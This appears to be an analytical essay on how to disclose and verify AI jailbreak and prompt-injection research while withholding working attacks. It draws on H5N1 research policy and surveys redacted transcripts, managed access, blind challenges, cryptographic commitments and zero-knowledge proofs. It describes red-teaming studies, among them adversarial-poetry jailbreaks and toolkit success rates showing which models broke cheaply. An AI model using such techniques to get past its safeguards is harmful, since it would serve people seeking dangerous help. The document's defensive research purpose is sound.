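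The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has been the most prominent critic of the experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, start from an estimate of two laboratory infections for every 1,000 years of work in US high-containment laboratories. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is:

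1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

They cite an estimate that an influenza infection of this kind has at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. The chance that the ten-year program starts an outbreak is then:

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

They also give a range of 5% to 60% for the chance of an outbreak, which would put the program's total risk between about 1% and 11%. Even 1% is a lot if the outbreak could become a pandemic. However, the infection rate is for high-containment laboratories in general, and a team that takes extra precautions with an enhanced virus may have a lower rate.

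Lipsitch and Galvani also doubt the benefits. Between 2008 and 2013, a major public database received about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were more than eight months old when they became public, so a list of warning signs would have been little use for spotting a pandemic early. They argue that the same genetic change can have different effects in different strains, and that computer models and studies of single viral proteins are safer and would teach more. They object to publication partly because it helps less careful laboratories repeat the work, so a paper can contribute to an accident as well as an attack.

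Fouchier has estimated that the chance of a serious accident is close to zero. He and Kawaoka belonged to Scientists for Science, a group that called research on dangerous pathogens safe and essential. The group also argued that nobody can weigh the risks and benefits accurately because research results are so often unexpected. Lipsitch and Galvani use the same uncertainty to argue for the opposite policy, a quantitative and impartial assessment before any more experiments.

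Imperiale and Casadevall take a position in between. They support weighing risks and benefits, but expect the numbers to remain too uncertain to settle the dispute. They would first decide which scientific questions matter most, and accept more risk to answer those. A gain-of-function experiment in safe conditions might be justified if it tests whether a wild virus could adapt to spread among mammals, but not if it gives HIV a new way to spread. They also want a national board to help journals, which often decide alone whether to publish such work. They say the two camps of 2014 disagreed less than they seemed to, and that some scientists signed both sides' statements.

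### The rules since 2012

The US government responded mainly by controlling which experiments it funded. Epstein traces the policies up to 2024, and the last two rows of the table cover later changes.

| Date | What the government did | Research affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told funding agencies to review dual-use research | Work with 15 pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven risky effects |
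| February 2013 | Set conditions for funding | Experiments likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals |
| October 2014 | Paused funding | Experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| 2017 | Replaced the health department's pause with a review above the level of the funding agency | Work likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen |
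| May 2024 | Merged the earlier policies into one | A broader group of pathogens, including those that cause moderate disease |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding by executive order | Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | Banned funding | Dangerous gain-of-function research, under a new definition |

The March 2012 policy would have covered both H5N1 projects if it had existed when the teams applied for funding. Officials could then have discussed the risks with the researchers years before there was a paper.

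The government also changed what it expected researchers to do with their results. Under the 2013 conditions, it would fund an H5N1 experiment only if the researchers were likely to share the information broadly. The 2017 version instead required them to communicate results "responsibly". Epstein explains that broad sharing could sometimes make misuse more likely.

Under the 2017 review, the health department evaluated only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of the third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens the review was meant to cover, though some of the 63 may work at the same institution. Epstein thinks either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was not being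 reviewed. Under either explanation, the weakness is that advance review depends on people recognizing their own work as risky.

The 2024 policy was clearer in several respects. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the government wouldn't give the public more detailed information. Epstein's main criticism is that it dropped earlier policies' requirement for evidence that a pathogen could plausibly cause a pandemic without the experiment. Without that requirement, a scientist could propose creating an entirely new threat for the basic knowledge it might provide.

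In May 2025, the month the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. The government issued the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and bans federal funding for research likely to achieve one of them if the consequences for society could be serious. If a project only might meet that definition, an independent board must review it before the government can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

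The government gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to set up the board and until November 17 to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and review system are in place. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that 40 projects would stay suspended. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

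Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter rules, thinks agencies could apply the new ones in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The funding ban doesn't apply to privately funded research, though the government plans to look into that, and it generally doesn't apply to purely computational work. A White House group will monitor developments where biology and AI overlap.

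The 2026 policy only suggests that journals "consider" extra review for papers on potentially dangerous work. But researchers may have to accept limits on sharing information as a condition of funding, such as a requirement to warn a publisher before submitting a manuscript. The decision about what to withhold can therefore come before the experiment, when there is still time to arrange who will receive the details.

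### How well does the comparison with AI attacks hold?

AI attacks resemble the H5N1 work in some respects and differ sharply in others.

| | H5N1 experiments | Jailbreaks and prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The worst case is a pandemic | Usually far lower, but a universal jailbreak could help someone build a weapon |
| Ease of repetition | Takes a laboratory, training and time | Often takes only the prompt and an account |
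| Possibility of a fix | Vaccines and treatments take time to develop and reach people | A developer can update a closed model for everyone at once, but can't patch downloaded copies of an open-weight one |
| People able to do the work | A fairly small group of specialists | Many researchers, companies and hobbyists |
| Who can review it | Advisory boards, funding agencies and universities | Mostly the developer of the model |

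An H5N1 paper could contribute to a much worse disaster than a typical jailbreak could, but far fewer people could use it. Harm from a published jailbreak is therefore more likely to come soon and from unskilled people, and withholding the exact wording does more good than it would if readers needed a laboratory to use it. The two risks overlap when a jailbreak gets a model to help with biological weapons. Even then, the user would have to do the laboratory work, so the danger depends on how much the model can make up for the skill the user lacks.

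The biggest difference between the pathogen disputes and AI jailbreaks is the possibility of a fix. If the journals had redacted the H5N1 papers, it is hard to say when they could safely have released the rest. The editors of the botulinum paper decided to withhold details until there was an antidote, but the secrecy made an antidote harder to develop. Withholding a jailbreak of a closed model doesn't create this problem, because the developer can work from a private report. Open-weight models are more like the H5N1 case.

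The sharing problem that made redaction unworkable in 2012 is also smaller for closed models. Officials and scientists in many countries had reason to want the H5N1 methods, but only a handful of companies need a jailbreak prompt to repair their models. A government could still hinder sharing by treating the prompt as a controlled export, as the US did with Fable 5 itself. Independent researchers who want to check the result face much the same problem as the scientists who couldn't verify the botulinum toxin, and nobody has the job of deciding which researchers should get the prompt.

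The H5N1 work could be controlled because few people were able to do it. Thirty-nine scientists could announce a pause, and many depended on the same few funding agencies. A pause by 39 jailbreak researchers would hardly be noticed. Hobbyists don't need grants, so restricting government funding would mainly stop university researchers, who are among the most likely to report what they find.

Reviewing experiments before they start also makes less sense for most AI attacks. Creating an enhanced virus is dangerous even if nobody publishes the work, whereas testing a jailbreak on a chatbot usually harms nobody unless the prompt or the answers get out. Tests on AI agents can be an exception, because an agent connected to live computer systems could do damage during the experiment. Researchers should have somebody review the safeguards for those tests in advance, much as universities do for biology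 experiments.

For other tests, the communication plan Ehrlich suggests is more useful than requiring permission. Before trying to get weapons information out of a model, a team could decide where to store the answers, who may read them, which developers to tell and what to publish if the attack works. Deciding this early would avoid the situation the NSABB faced, when the result was finished, the public was paying attention and there was nowhere to send the sensitive part.

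Finding an impartial reviewer is difficult in both fields. Ehrlich wanted to limit the role of any agency that had funded the research under review, because it would have an interest in publication. A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in keeping it unpublished. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) argues that the government should publish its reviews of risky pathogen research before the work begins. The 2026 policy requires the new board to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. A board that reviewed jailbreaks could follow the same rules without publishing any prompts.

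## How can a result be checked when the attack is withheld?

Outsiders can check a withheld attack by testing what it does instead of reading it. The strongest test is a blind challenge. A checker picks requests the authors haven't seen, someone independent runs the attack on them, and experts grade the answers without knowing which ones the attack produced. Weaker methods are easier and more common. A cryptographic commitment, for example, proves that the authors had a particular file by a certain date, but not that the attack in it works.

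With every method, outsiders still have to trust somebody.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcripts | What kind of answer the authors say they got | That the model gave it, and how often | The authors |
| Sharing on request | The whole result, to people who receive the files | Anything, to people the authors turn down | The authors' choice of recipients, and the recipients |
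| Managed access | The whole result, to people a custodian admits | Anything, to everyone else | The custodian and the people it admits |
| Confirmation by a developer or government | That the attack worked when they tried it | Usually the success rate and the severity | The developer or government |
| Private test set | That developers couldn't train on a public copy | That the questions and scoring are sound | The owner of the test |
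| Blind challenge | The success rate on new requests, within a margin | Results on other models, dates and kinds of request | The checker, the operator and the graders |
| Cryptographic commitment | That the authors had a file by a certain date, once they reveal it | That the attack works | Whoever records the date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a secret input passes a public test | That the test measures the right thing | The people who wrote the test and the proof software |

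### What outsiders could check in the poetry paper

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that chat models often answer harmful requests written as poems. The team wrote 20 such poems in English and Italian and sent each one once to each of 25 models, which gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. They withheld these poems but printed a harmless one about baking a cake to show what the others were like.

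The paper gives a success rate for every model and every poem, so readers can check some of the arithmetic. The 25 model rates average 62%, as reported. Readers can also find mistakes. The text puts the Claude models at 45% to 55%, but the table lists them at 45%, 35% and 10%. The introduction says people rated 5% of all outputs, but the methods section gives 600 out of about 60,000, which is 1%. These errors don't overturn the main result, but they are a reason to want a check on the parts readers can't see.

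A second experiment was easier to repeat. The team took 1,200 harmful prompts from an existing MLCommons benchmark and had an AI model rewrite them as verse. The success rate rose from 8% for the original prompts to 43% for the poems. The paper names the model that did the rewriting and describes its instructions, but those instructions included five of the withheld poems as examples of style. Another team could write five poems of its own and run a similar experiment. But if its success rate was 20%, it couldn't tell whether the original figure was too high or its five poems were worse examples.

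Outsiders can also run the three open-weight models used as judges, but they can't rescore the answers to the poems without having them. The team counted an answer as unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, even without giving usable instructions. It argues that its scoring was conservative and that the true rates are probably higher. Nobody can settle this without the answers, and Nguyen and colleagues showed that the choice of judge can make a very large difference.

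"Universal" in the earlier paper's title means a non-trivial success rate on every family of models tested, according to *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up by the same team. Overall, the converted poems passed the 75% that FAR.AI requires on only two of the 25 models.

Nobody outside the original team seems to have published a test of the 20 poems. The same team ran the follow-up, which tested 40 stories instead. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) comes from outside the team, but it restates the 62% figure without repeating the test. News sites also reported the result widely, using the team's own numbers.

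The team's reasons for secrecy are hard to reconcile with how easy the attack appears to be. Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* reports that co-author Matteo Prandi considered the poems too dangerous to publish but also called them something "that almost everybody can do". DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports that the team had no specialist poet, and that co-author Federico Pierucci joked that better poets might have reached 100%. If almost anybody can write these poems, withholding 20 of them prevents little misuse, and other researchers can test the idea with their own. Secrecy protects more if writing them takes unusual skill, but then only the team can show that the 62% is right.

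### Redacted transcripts

A redacted transcript records an exchange with a model but leaves out the dangerous parts. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), prints shortened answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Such extracts give some idea of what the model would discuss. But the missing details usually determine whether the instructions would work, and a single transcript can't show how often the attack succeeds. A dishonest author could also make up a transcript.

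Publishing the record of every attempt is much more useful. *ADVERSA*, the study that withheld its attack prompts, ran an attacking model against three target models in 15 conversations and counted four successes. It also withheld two of the five harmful goals, but released the code, the conversation logs, and each judge's scores and written reasons. Outsiders can therefore recount the successes and question the scoring, which matters because the three target models also served as the judges.

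Complete records can also reveal problems unrelated to the judge. In three turns of the conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacking model refused to write an attack. The paper acknowledges that these refusals account for part of Gemini's apparent strength. A reader who saw only the attacks' success rate of one in five could not have known about them.

Good records can't make up for a small test, though. Four successes in 15 conversations give a rate of 27%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 52%. The paper lists the attacking model among its releases, so others can generate new attacks and run more conversations. This helps replication but weakens the case for withholding the original prompts.

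### Sharing on request and managed access

FAR.AI also has an unredacted version of its report, which government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and "established security researchers" can request by giving their name, organization and intended use. Recipients can check far more than readers of the public version can. But FAR.AI decides who counts as established, so a student who suspects a mistake would probably find it harder to get a copy than a government laboratory would.

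Everyone else benefits only if recipients say what they found. Authors could agree in advance that recipients may publish any conclusion, including an unfavorable one, as long as they leave out the attack. Without that promise, a recipient's silence could mean that they agreed with the result, didn't check it, or felt unable to object.

Under managed access, a custodian decides who gets the material, using rules set in advance. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., *Science*, 2025) is a good example from biology. The team used AI to redesign known dangerous proteins. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences, and it missed many of the redesigned versions. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing.

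The researchers gave their sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which grants access in tiers according to how hazardous the material is. Applicants have to identify themselves and explain how they plan to use the material, and those who get access sign an agreement. The plan also covers releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and finding a new custodian if IBBIS closes.

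A custodian for jailbreaks could put the scoring code in a public tier, the model's answers in a restricted one, and the working prompts in a tier open to only a few laboratories. The US advisory board wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2012, but no agency would take on the job. The custodian would have to update the tiers often, because a prompt can become harmless as soon as the developer fixes the model. Someone would also have to pay for vetting applicants, and each person admitted could leak the material.

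Giving people access to the material doesn't guarantee that any of them will test it. A custodian could require at least one recipient to try to reproduce the result and publish a short verdict.

### Confirmation by a developer or a government

The developer is often best placed to confirm a jailbreak, because it knows which version of the model the researcher attacked and may still have a record of the exchange. Its confirmation is strong evidence, and its denial weaker evidence, because the developer has an interest in not admitting that its own product failed.

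FAR.AI sent the developers its unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. This gave them a chance to object, but a company that says nothing hasn't confirmed the results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester with no product to defend, measures how long its experts take to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) summarizes its tests without publishing any attacks. The institute has broken every system it tested, but getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

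The number of hours it takes to jailbreak a model is easy to understand and gives attackers little to copy, but it depends on who does the work. As a team gets better at jailbreaking, new models will look weaker than they are, and outsiders can't correct for this without knowing who ran the tests and which methods they used. The figure is most useful for comparing models that the same people tested at about the same time.

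The biggest recent case of government confirmation concerns cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Before the announcement, both companies had told the US government about their findings and sought its advice on the content and timing of any disclosure. The companies named no algorithms, and they will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). As with Amazon's unpublished report on Fable 5, outsiders have to rely on people who have seen the evidence.

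It is unclear from the word "separately" whether both companies found the same weakness. If they did, each result supports the other, almost as an independent replication would. Otherwise, neither company has confirmed the other's work.

The best outside support comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). The agency has its own experts and no stake in either company. But it learned of the discovery from the US government, and it isn't clear whether it repeated the work or only reviewed what it received.

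Official confirmation also left the severity unclear. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US bodies, including the National Security Agency, said on December 2 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be true, since a flaw may endanger government secrets long before it affects the public, but outsiders lacked the details to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

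Organizations can act on this warning without knowing the flaw by moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected. Both companies have brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. A warning about an unspecified jailbreak gives the public no such way to protect itself.

### Private tests and attack toolkits

A private test set is a collection of questions that the tester never publishes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but publishes each model's results. In November 2026, for example, it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

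Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, which have paid participants more than $1 million in prizes. In a November contest covering 24 models, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Results that draw on many outside participants would be hard to invent. But the public can't inspect the private questions, and Gray Swan runs both the contests and the tests.

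Private questions also don't stay entirely private when the model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. A developer that wanted to cheat could search its records for them. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing questions regularly. They could also publish the old ones, if they are safe to release, so outsiders could judge the quality of past tests.

FAR.AI also keeps its attacks private and expresses the results as a price. Its toolkit contains 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. The team tested 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks the team found for the four main models.

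| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs depend mainly on how many combinations an attacker would have to try. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI combines these success rates with the cost of testing and corrects for combinations that are nearly the same.

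A result of zero can't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. If a share q of all random combinations works, the chance of finding none in 1,000 is:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is still about 5% when q is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with up to about three working combinations per thousand. That is why FAR.AI gives a minimum cost for the two strongest models. The limit applies only to this toolkit. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against strong safeguards, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the team withheld some attacks.

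FAR.AI tested the combinations in three stages to avoid counting any that succeeded by luck. Each combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 different requests, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. The full set seems to include the 32 requests from the earlier stages, so only 40 would have been new in the last stage. Reusing requests on which a combination has already done well tends to raise its score slightly.

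The automated judge erred mostly by missing successful attacks. FAR.AI's staff labeled 600 responses by hand and, after reviewing the disagreements, found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The staff were not experts in the weapons concerned, and the team did not check whether the models' instructions were accurate. The results therefore show that two of the models gave detailed and relevant answers to harmful requests, but not that the answers would have worked.

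Another team could check the ranking without any of FAR.AI's prompts. The report gives the model versions, the weeks of testing and the main settings, and many of the techniques are public. A team using a different toolkit would get different prices, but if it also broke Grok 4.5 easily and failed against Fable 5, that would be good evidence for FAR.AI's main conclusion. The exact $58 figure is much harder to check because it is based on an attacker having FAR.AI's tools.

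### A blind challenge

Suppose that a team has a new jailbreak that it considers too dangerous to publish, and reports that it works on most harmful requests. A blind challenge could go like this:

1. **The authors fix the attack.** They write down the technique, how to apply it to any request, the model version and the number of tries allowed. They publish a cryptographic commitment to the file.
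2. **A checker picks the requests.** The checker draws 40 at random from a larger collection that the authors have never seen.
3. **An independent operator runs the attack.** The operator confirms that the file matches the commitment, then applies the attack to the 40 requests from an account the authors don't control.
4. **The operator runs a comparison.** This means sending the same 40 requests without the attack, with the same number of tries.
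5. **Experts grade the answers.** They get all 80 in random order and aren't told which came from the attack.
6. **The checker publishes the result.** Everyone agrees to this beforehand, so the authors can't hide a failure.

An operator who is not one of the authors needs to run the attack. If the authors ran it themselves, they could rewrite it for each request or take the answers from an uncensored model. Using an operator means showing the attack to one more person, but far more people would see it if it were published. A conference's artifact committee could be the operator if the authors were willing to trust it.

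Blinding the graders is hard because an answer's style can reveal the attack. For example, an attack that uses poetry may get answers in verse. Someone could rewrite the answers in a neutral style before grading, but might accidentally add or remove important details. A simpler safeguard is to have at least two experts grade every answer separately, and to publish how often they disagreed.

Suppose that the experts count 24 of the 40 attack answers as successes. The measured success rate, p, is 24/40, or 60%. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval is the Wilson formula, which FAR.AI also uses for its judge's error rates. With n requests and z = 1.96, it is:

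[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 40, this gives an interval of about 45% to 74%, which would be compatible with a claimed success rate of 62% but not with a claim of 90%.

Forty requests are enough to expose a greatly exaggerated success rate. If the attack worked on only 20% of requests, the chance of 24 or more successes would be less than one in 20 million. But 40 requests are too few to show that the attack is better than a similar one that succeeds 55% of the time. Testing 160 requests and getting the same 60% success rate (24 of 40) would narrow the confidence interval to about 52% to 67%, and would take four times as much grading.

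The comparison shows how much the attack contributes. If two of the 40 plain requests succeed, the attack has raised the success rate from 5% to 60%. If 20 of them succeed, the model was already easy to misuse and the attack adds little.

The interval covers only the luck of which requests the checker happened to draw, not mistakes in grading. If the graders made errors at the same rates as FAR.AI's automated judge, the estimate of the true success rate would be:

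(0.600 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 78%

Here 0.764 is the share of real successes that the judge catches. Experts would probably do better, but the checker should still measure their error rates, for example by including answers whose correct grade is known.

The result also applies only to one model on one date and to the kinds of request in the collection. The checker therefore needs to describe the collection, even if the requests are too sensitive to publish.

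A blind challenge can test a technique, but not a fixed set of prompts. Each of the 20 handwritten poems contained its own harmful request, so an operator couldn't have applied them to 40 new requests. The poetry team could have written new poems for the checker's requests within a time limit, but that would have tested the team's skill as well as the method. It could also have given its conversion instructions to an operator, who would then have needed no help from the team.

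Some attacks can be checked without graders. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), describes a complete attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours, and anyone with the code can check that it recovers secret keys and signs messages of their choice. An attacker could also keep the code private and show that the attack works by signing a message the checker picks. The post contrasts this with a modest speed-up of an attack on the AES cipher. Computer-checkable proofs may help there, but human experts often still have to confirm that the proof states the right claim.

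Prompt injections are often closer to the HAWK case than jailbreaks are. A checker can put a random secret in a test mailbox and see whether the attack extracts it, so nobody needs to judge the quality of the answer.

### What a cryptographic commitment adds

A cryptographic commitment uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file that matches it. The authors combine their attack file, m, with a long random string, r, and publish only the result:

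h = H(r, m)

Later they reveal r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check whether it gives h. Without the random string, someone who suspected that the file held a short, familiar prompt could fingerprint likely candidates until one matched.

Outsiders can learn almost nothing from a commitment until the authors reveal the file, because the fingerprint could be of any file. Once the authors reveal it, the commitment proves that they had this exact file when they published the fingerprint. This can settle who found an attack first or show that nobody altered the file later.

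The commitment still doesn't prove that the attack ever worked. If the developer has fixed the model in the meantime, the prompt will fail, just as a prompt that never worked would. The authors could include the model's answers in the file, but they could have written those themselves. In a blind challenge, the commitment only stops the authors from changing the attack after they see the requests.

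Authors can also cheat by making many commitments. A team could commit to 100 speculative attacks, wait to see which one works, and reveal only that file. Readers should therefore ask for a complete list of a team's commitments, including those for attacks that failed.

Anthropic publishes a list of this kind for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, its dashboard had 7,349 entries, each with the fingerprint of one finding. An entry shows only the fingerprint and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, after which it also shows the status and severity. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws a finding, the entry stays on the list with a label, so the company can't quietly drop its mistakes.

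The dates are less reliable than the fingerprints. They come from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. A skeptical reader would need an independent archived copy of the page to confirm that an entry was public by a given date.

Anthropic uses other evidence to show that the flaws are real. Six outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Their review is a much better check than a fingerprint, but Anthropic engaged the firms and gives priority to the more serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the rest. It also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure, and by its count maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported. That number will lag behind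 the true total because fixes take time.

Researchers could keep a similar public list for jailbreaks. Each entry could show when they reported the attack, which company received it and whether an outside tester had confirmed it. They could reveal the technique after a fix. The outside tester would have to try the jailbreak early, since it may stop working before anyone outside sees it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

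A zero-knowledge proof shows that a secret input passes a public test without revealing the input. In a toy example from Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), someone proves that they know two numbers that add up to 5. Anyone can verify the proof, but nobody learns whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used such a proof in March 2026 for a real security finding. Its researchers had found more efficient ways for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break the encryption in minutes. This reduced the number of qubits needed by a factor of about 20.

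In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain why they withheld their quantum circuits but published a proof that they had circuits within stated limits on size and computing resources. The circuits, which are the instructions a quantum computer would follow, could help attackers. But announcing the result without proof could also do harm, because fear alone can damage confidence in a cryptocurrency.

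Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 random inputs and counts the resources it uses. The proof certifies that the program finished without finding an error and that the circuit stayed within the limits. Testing random inputs can't rule out every error, but it makes large ones very unlikely to slip through. A circuit that fails on one input in 1,000 would pass all the tests with a probability of:

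0.999⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.0001

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had an even better circuit. It had found bugs in Google's program that let a fake circuit break a basic rule of quantum computing and leave its most resource-intensive operations uncounted. The forged proof passed Google's original checker and looked just like a genuine one. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

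The forgery shows that readers still had to trust the program that tested the circuits, even though they no longer had to take Google's word about the circuits themselves. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published that program along with instructions for generating proofs. Authors who withhold an attack should likewise publish their scoring code, so that others can check whether it can be made to accept false results.

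The secret lasted about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) describes how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers and published circuits with similar resource requirements. Gidney, who had discovered the original improvement, had expected the proof not to last the year.

Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly, for three reasons. Announcing a secret solution draws more people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. A proof also lets criminals and governments know exactly whom to threaten for the answer. A convincing proof probably also attracts more rivals than a bare announcement, because they know they aren't wasting their time.

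A short period of secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than it was for Google's circuits. No quantum computer can run those circuits yet, so withholding them for two months prevented no immediate attacks. A jailbreak can do harm the day it is published, and two months may be long enough for the developer of a closed model to block it.

Using a zero-knowledge proof for a jailbreak would be difficult, however. The public program would have to run the language model on the secret prompt and judge the answer. Only the developer has the parameters of a closed model, so an outside researcher couldn't produce the proof alone. Even with an open-weight model, the proof would take a great deal of computing because it has to cover every step of the calculation.

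The judge is a bigger problem, because a zero-knowledge proof could show only that a piece of software had labeled the answer harmful. An author could search for a worthless answer that fools the software, much as Trail of Bits fooled Google's counter. The method would work better for a prompt injection against a small open-weight model, because the program would only have to check whether a planted secret appeared in the output.

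## What evidence should an attack paper give?

An attack paper needs far more evidence for some claims than for others. One harmful answer that a competent person has checked can show that a safeguard has a weakness. A claim about how often the attack works needs a record of every attempt, and a claim about real harm needs a study of what people can do with the answers. Authors can support most of these claims without publishing a working prompt, as long as somebody outside the team can run the attack.

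### Six claims and the evidence for each

No published standard covers all the claims that attack papers make, so this table draws on several sets of recommendations. For each claim, the table lists the minimum evidence that would support it and the least revealing release that would let others check it.

| Claim | Least evidence | Least revealing release |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | One harmful answer, which a competent person has confirmed, to a request the safeguards should block | The model, the date and a redacted answer, with confirmation from an outside tester |
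| The attack works at a stated rate | Results for every attempt on a described set of requests, with the controls discussed below | Scores for each attempt, the scoring code and an outside test on new requests |
| It is universal | A high rate throughout a stated domain, on requests the authors didn't use to develop the attack | Results by type of request, and an outside test on requests the checker picks |
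| It transfers | The unchanged attack works on other named models, and does better there than plain requests | Results for each model and version, and an outside test on at least one |
| A defense fails | Harmful answers get past the defense when it runs as its makers recommend | The defense's version and settings, and confirmation from its makers or an outside tester |
| Real harm follows | People with the attack do better at a harmful task than people without it, or investigators trace an actual incident to it | The study's design and results, with a statement from someone who has seen the withheld parts |

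Chouldechova and colleagues exempt "existence proofs" from their criticism of success rates, because a single successful attack isn't used to estimate anything. But the example only counts as evidence if the safeguards are meant to block the request. When the researchers read the 160 "harmful" requests behind an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, they found some that only asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

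FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, which is a reasonable minimum. The test requests also have to be ones that were not used to develop the attack. If researchers keep adjusting an attack until it works on 50 requests, its success on those 50 is weak evidence that it would work on another.

To show that an attack transfers, researchers must test it on other models without changing it. If they retune it for each model, they have shown that the method works on several models, but not that a prompt written for one works on another. Evertz and colleagues advise authors to limit their claims to the models they tested, unless those models are a diverse and representative set.

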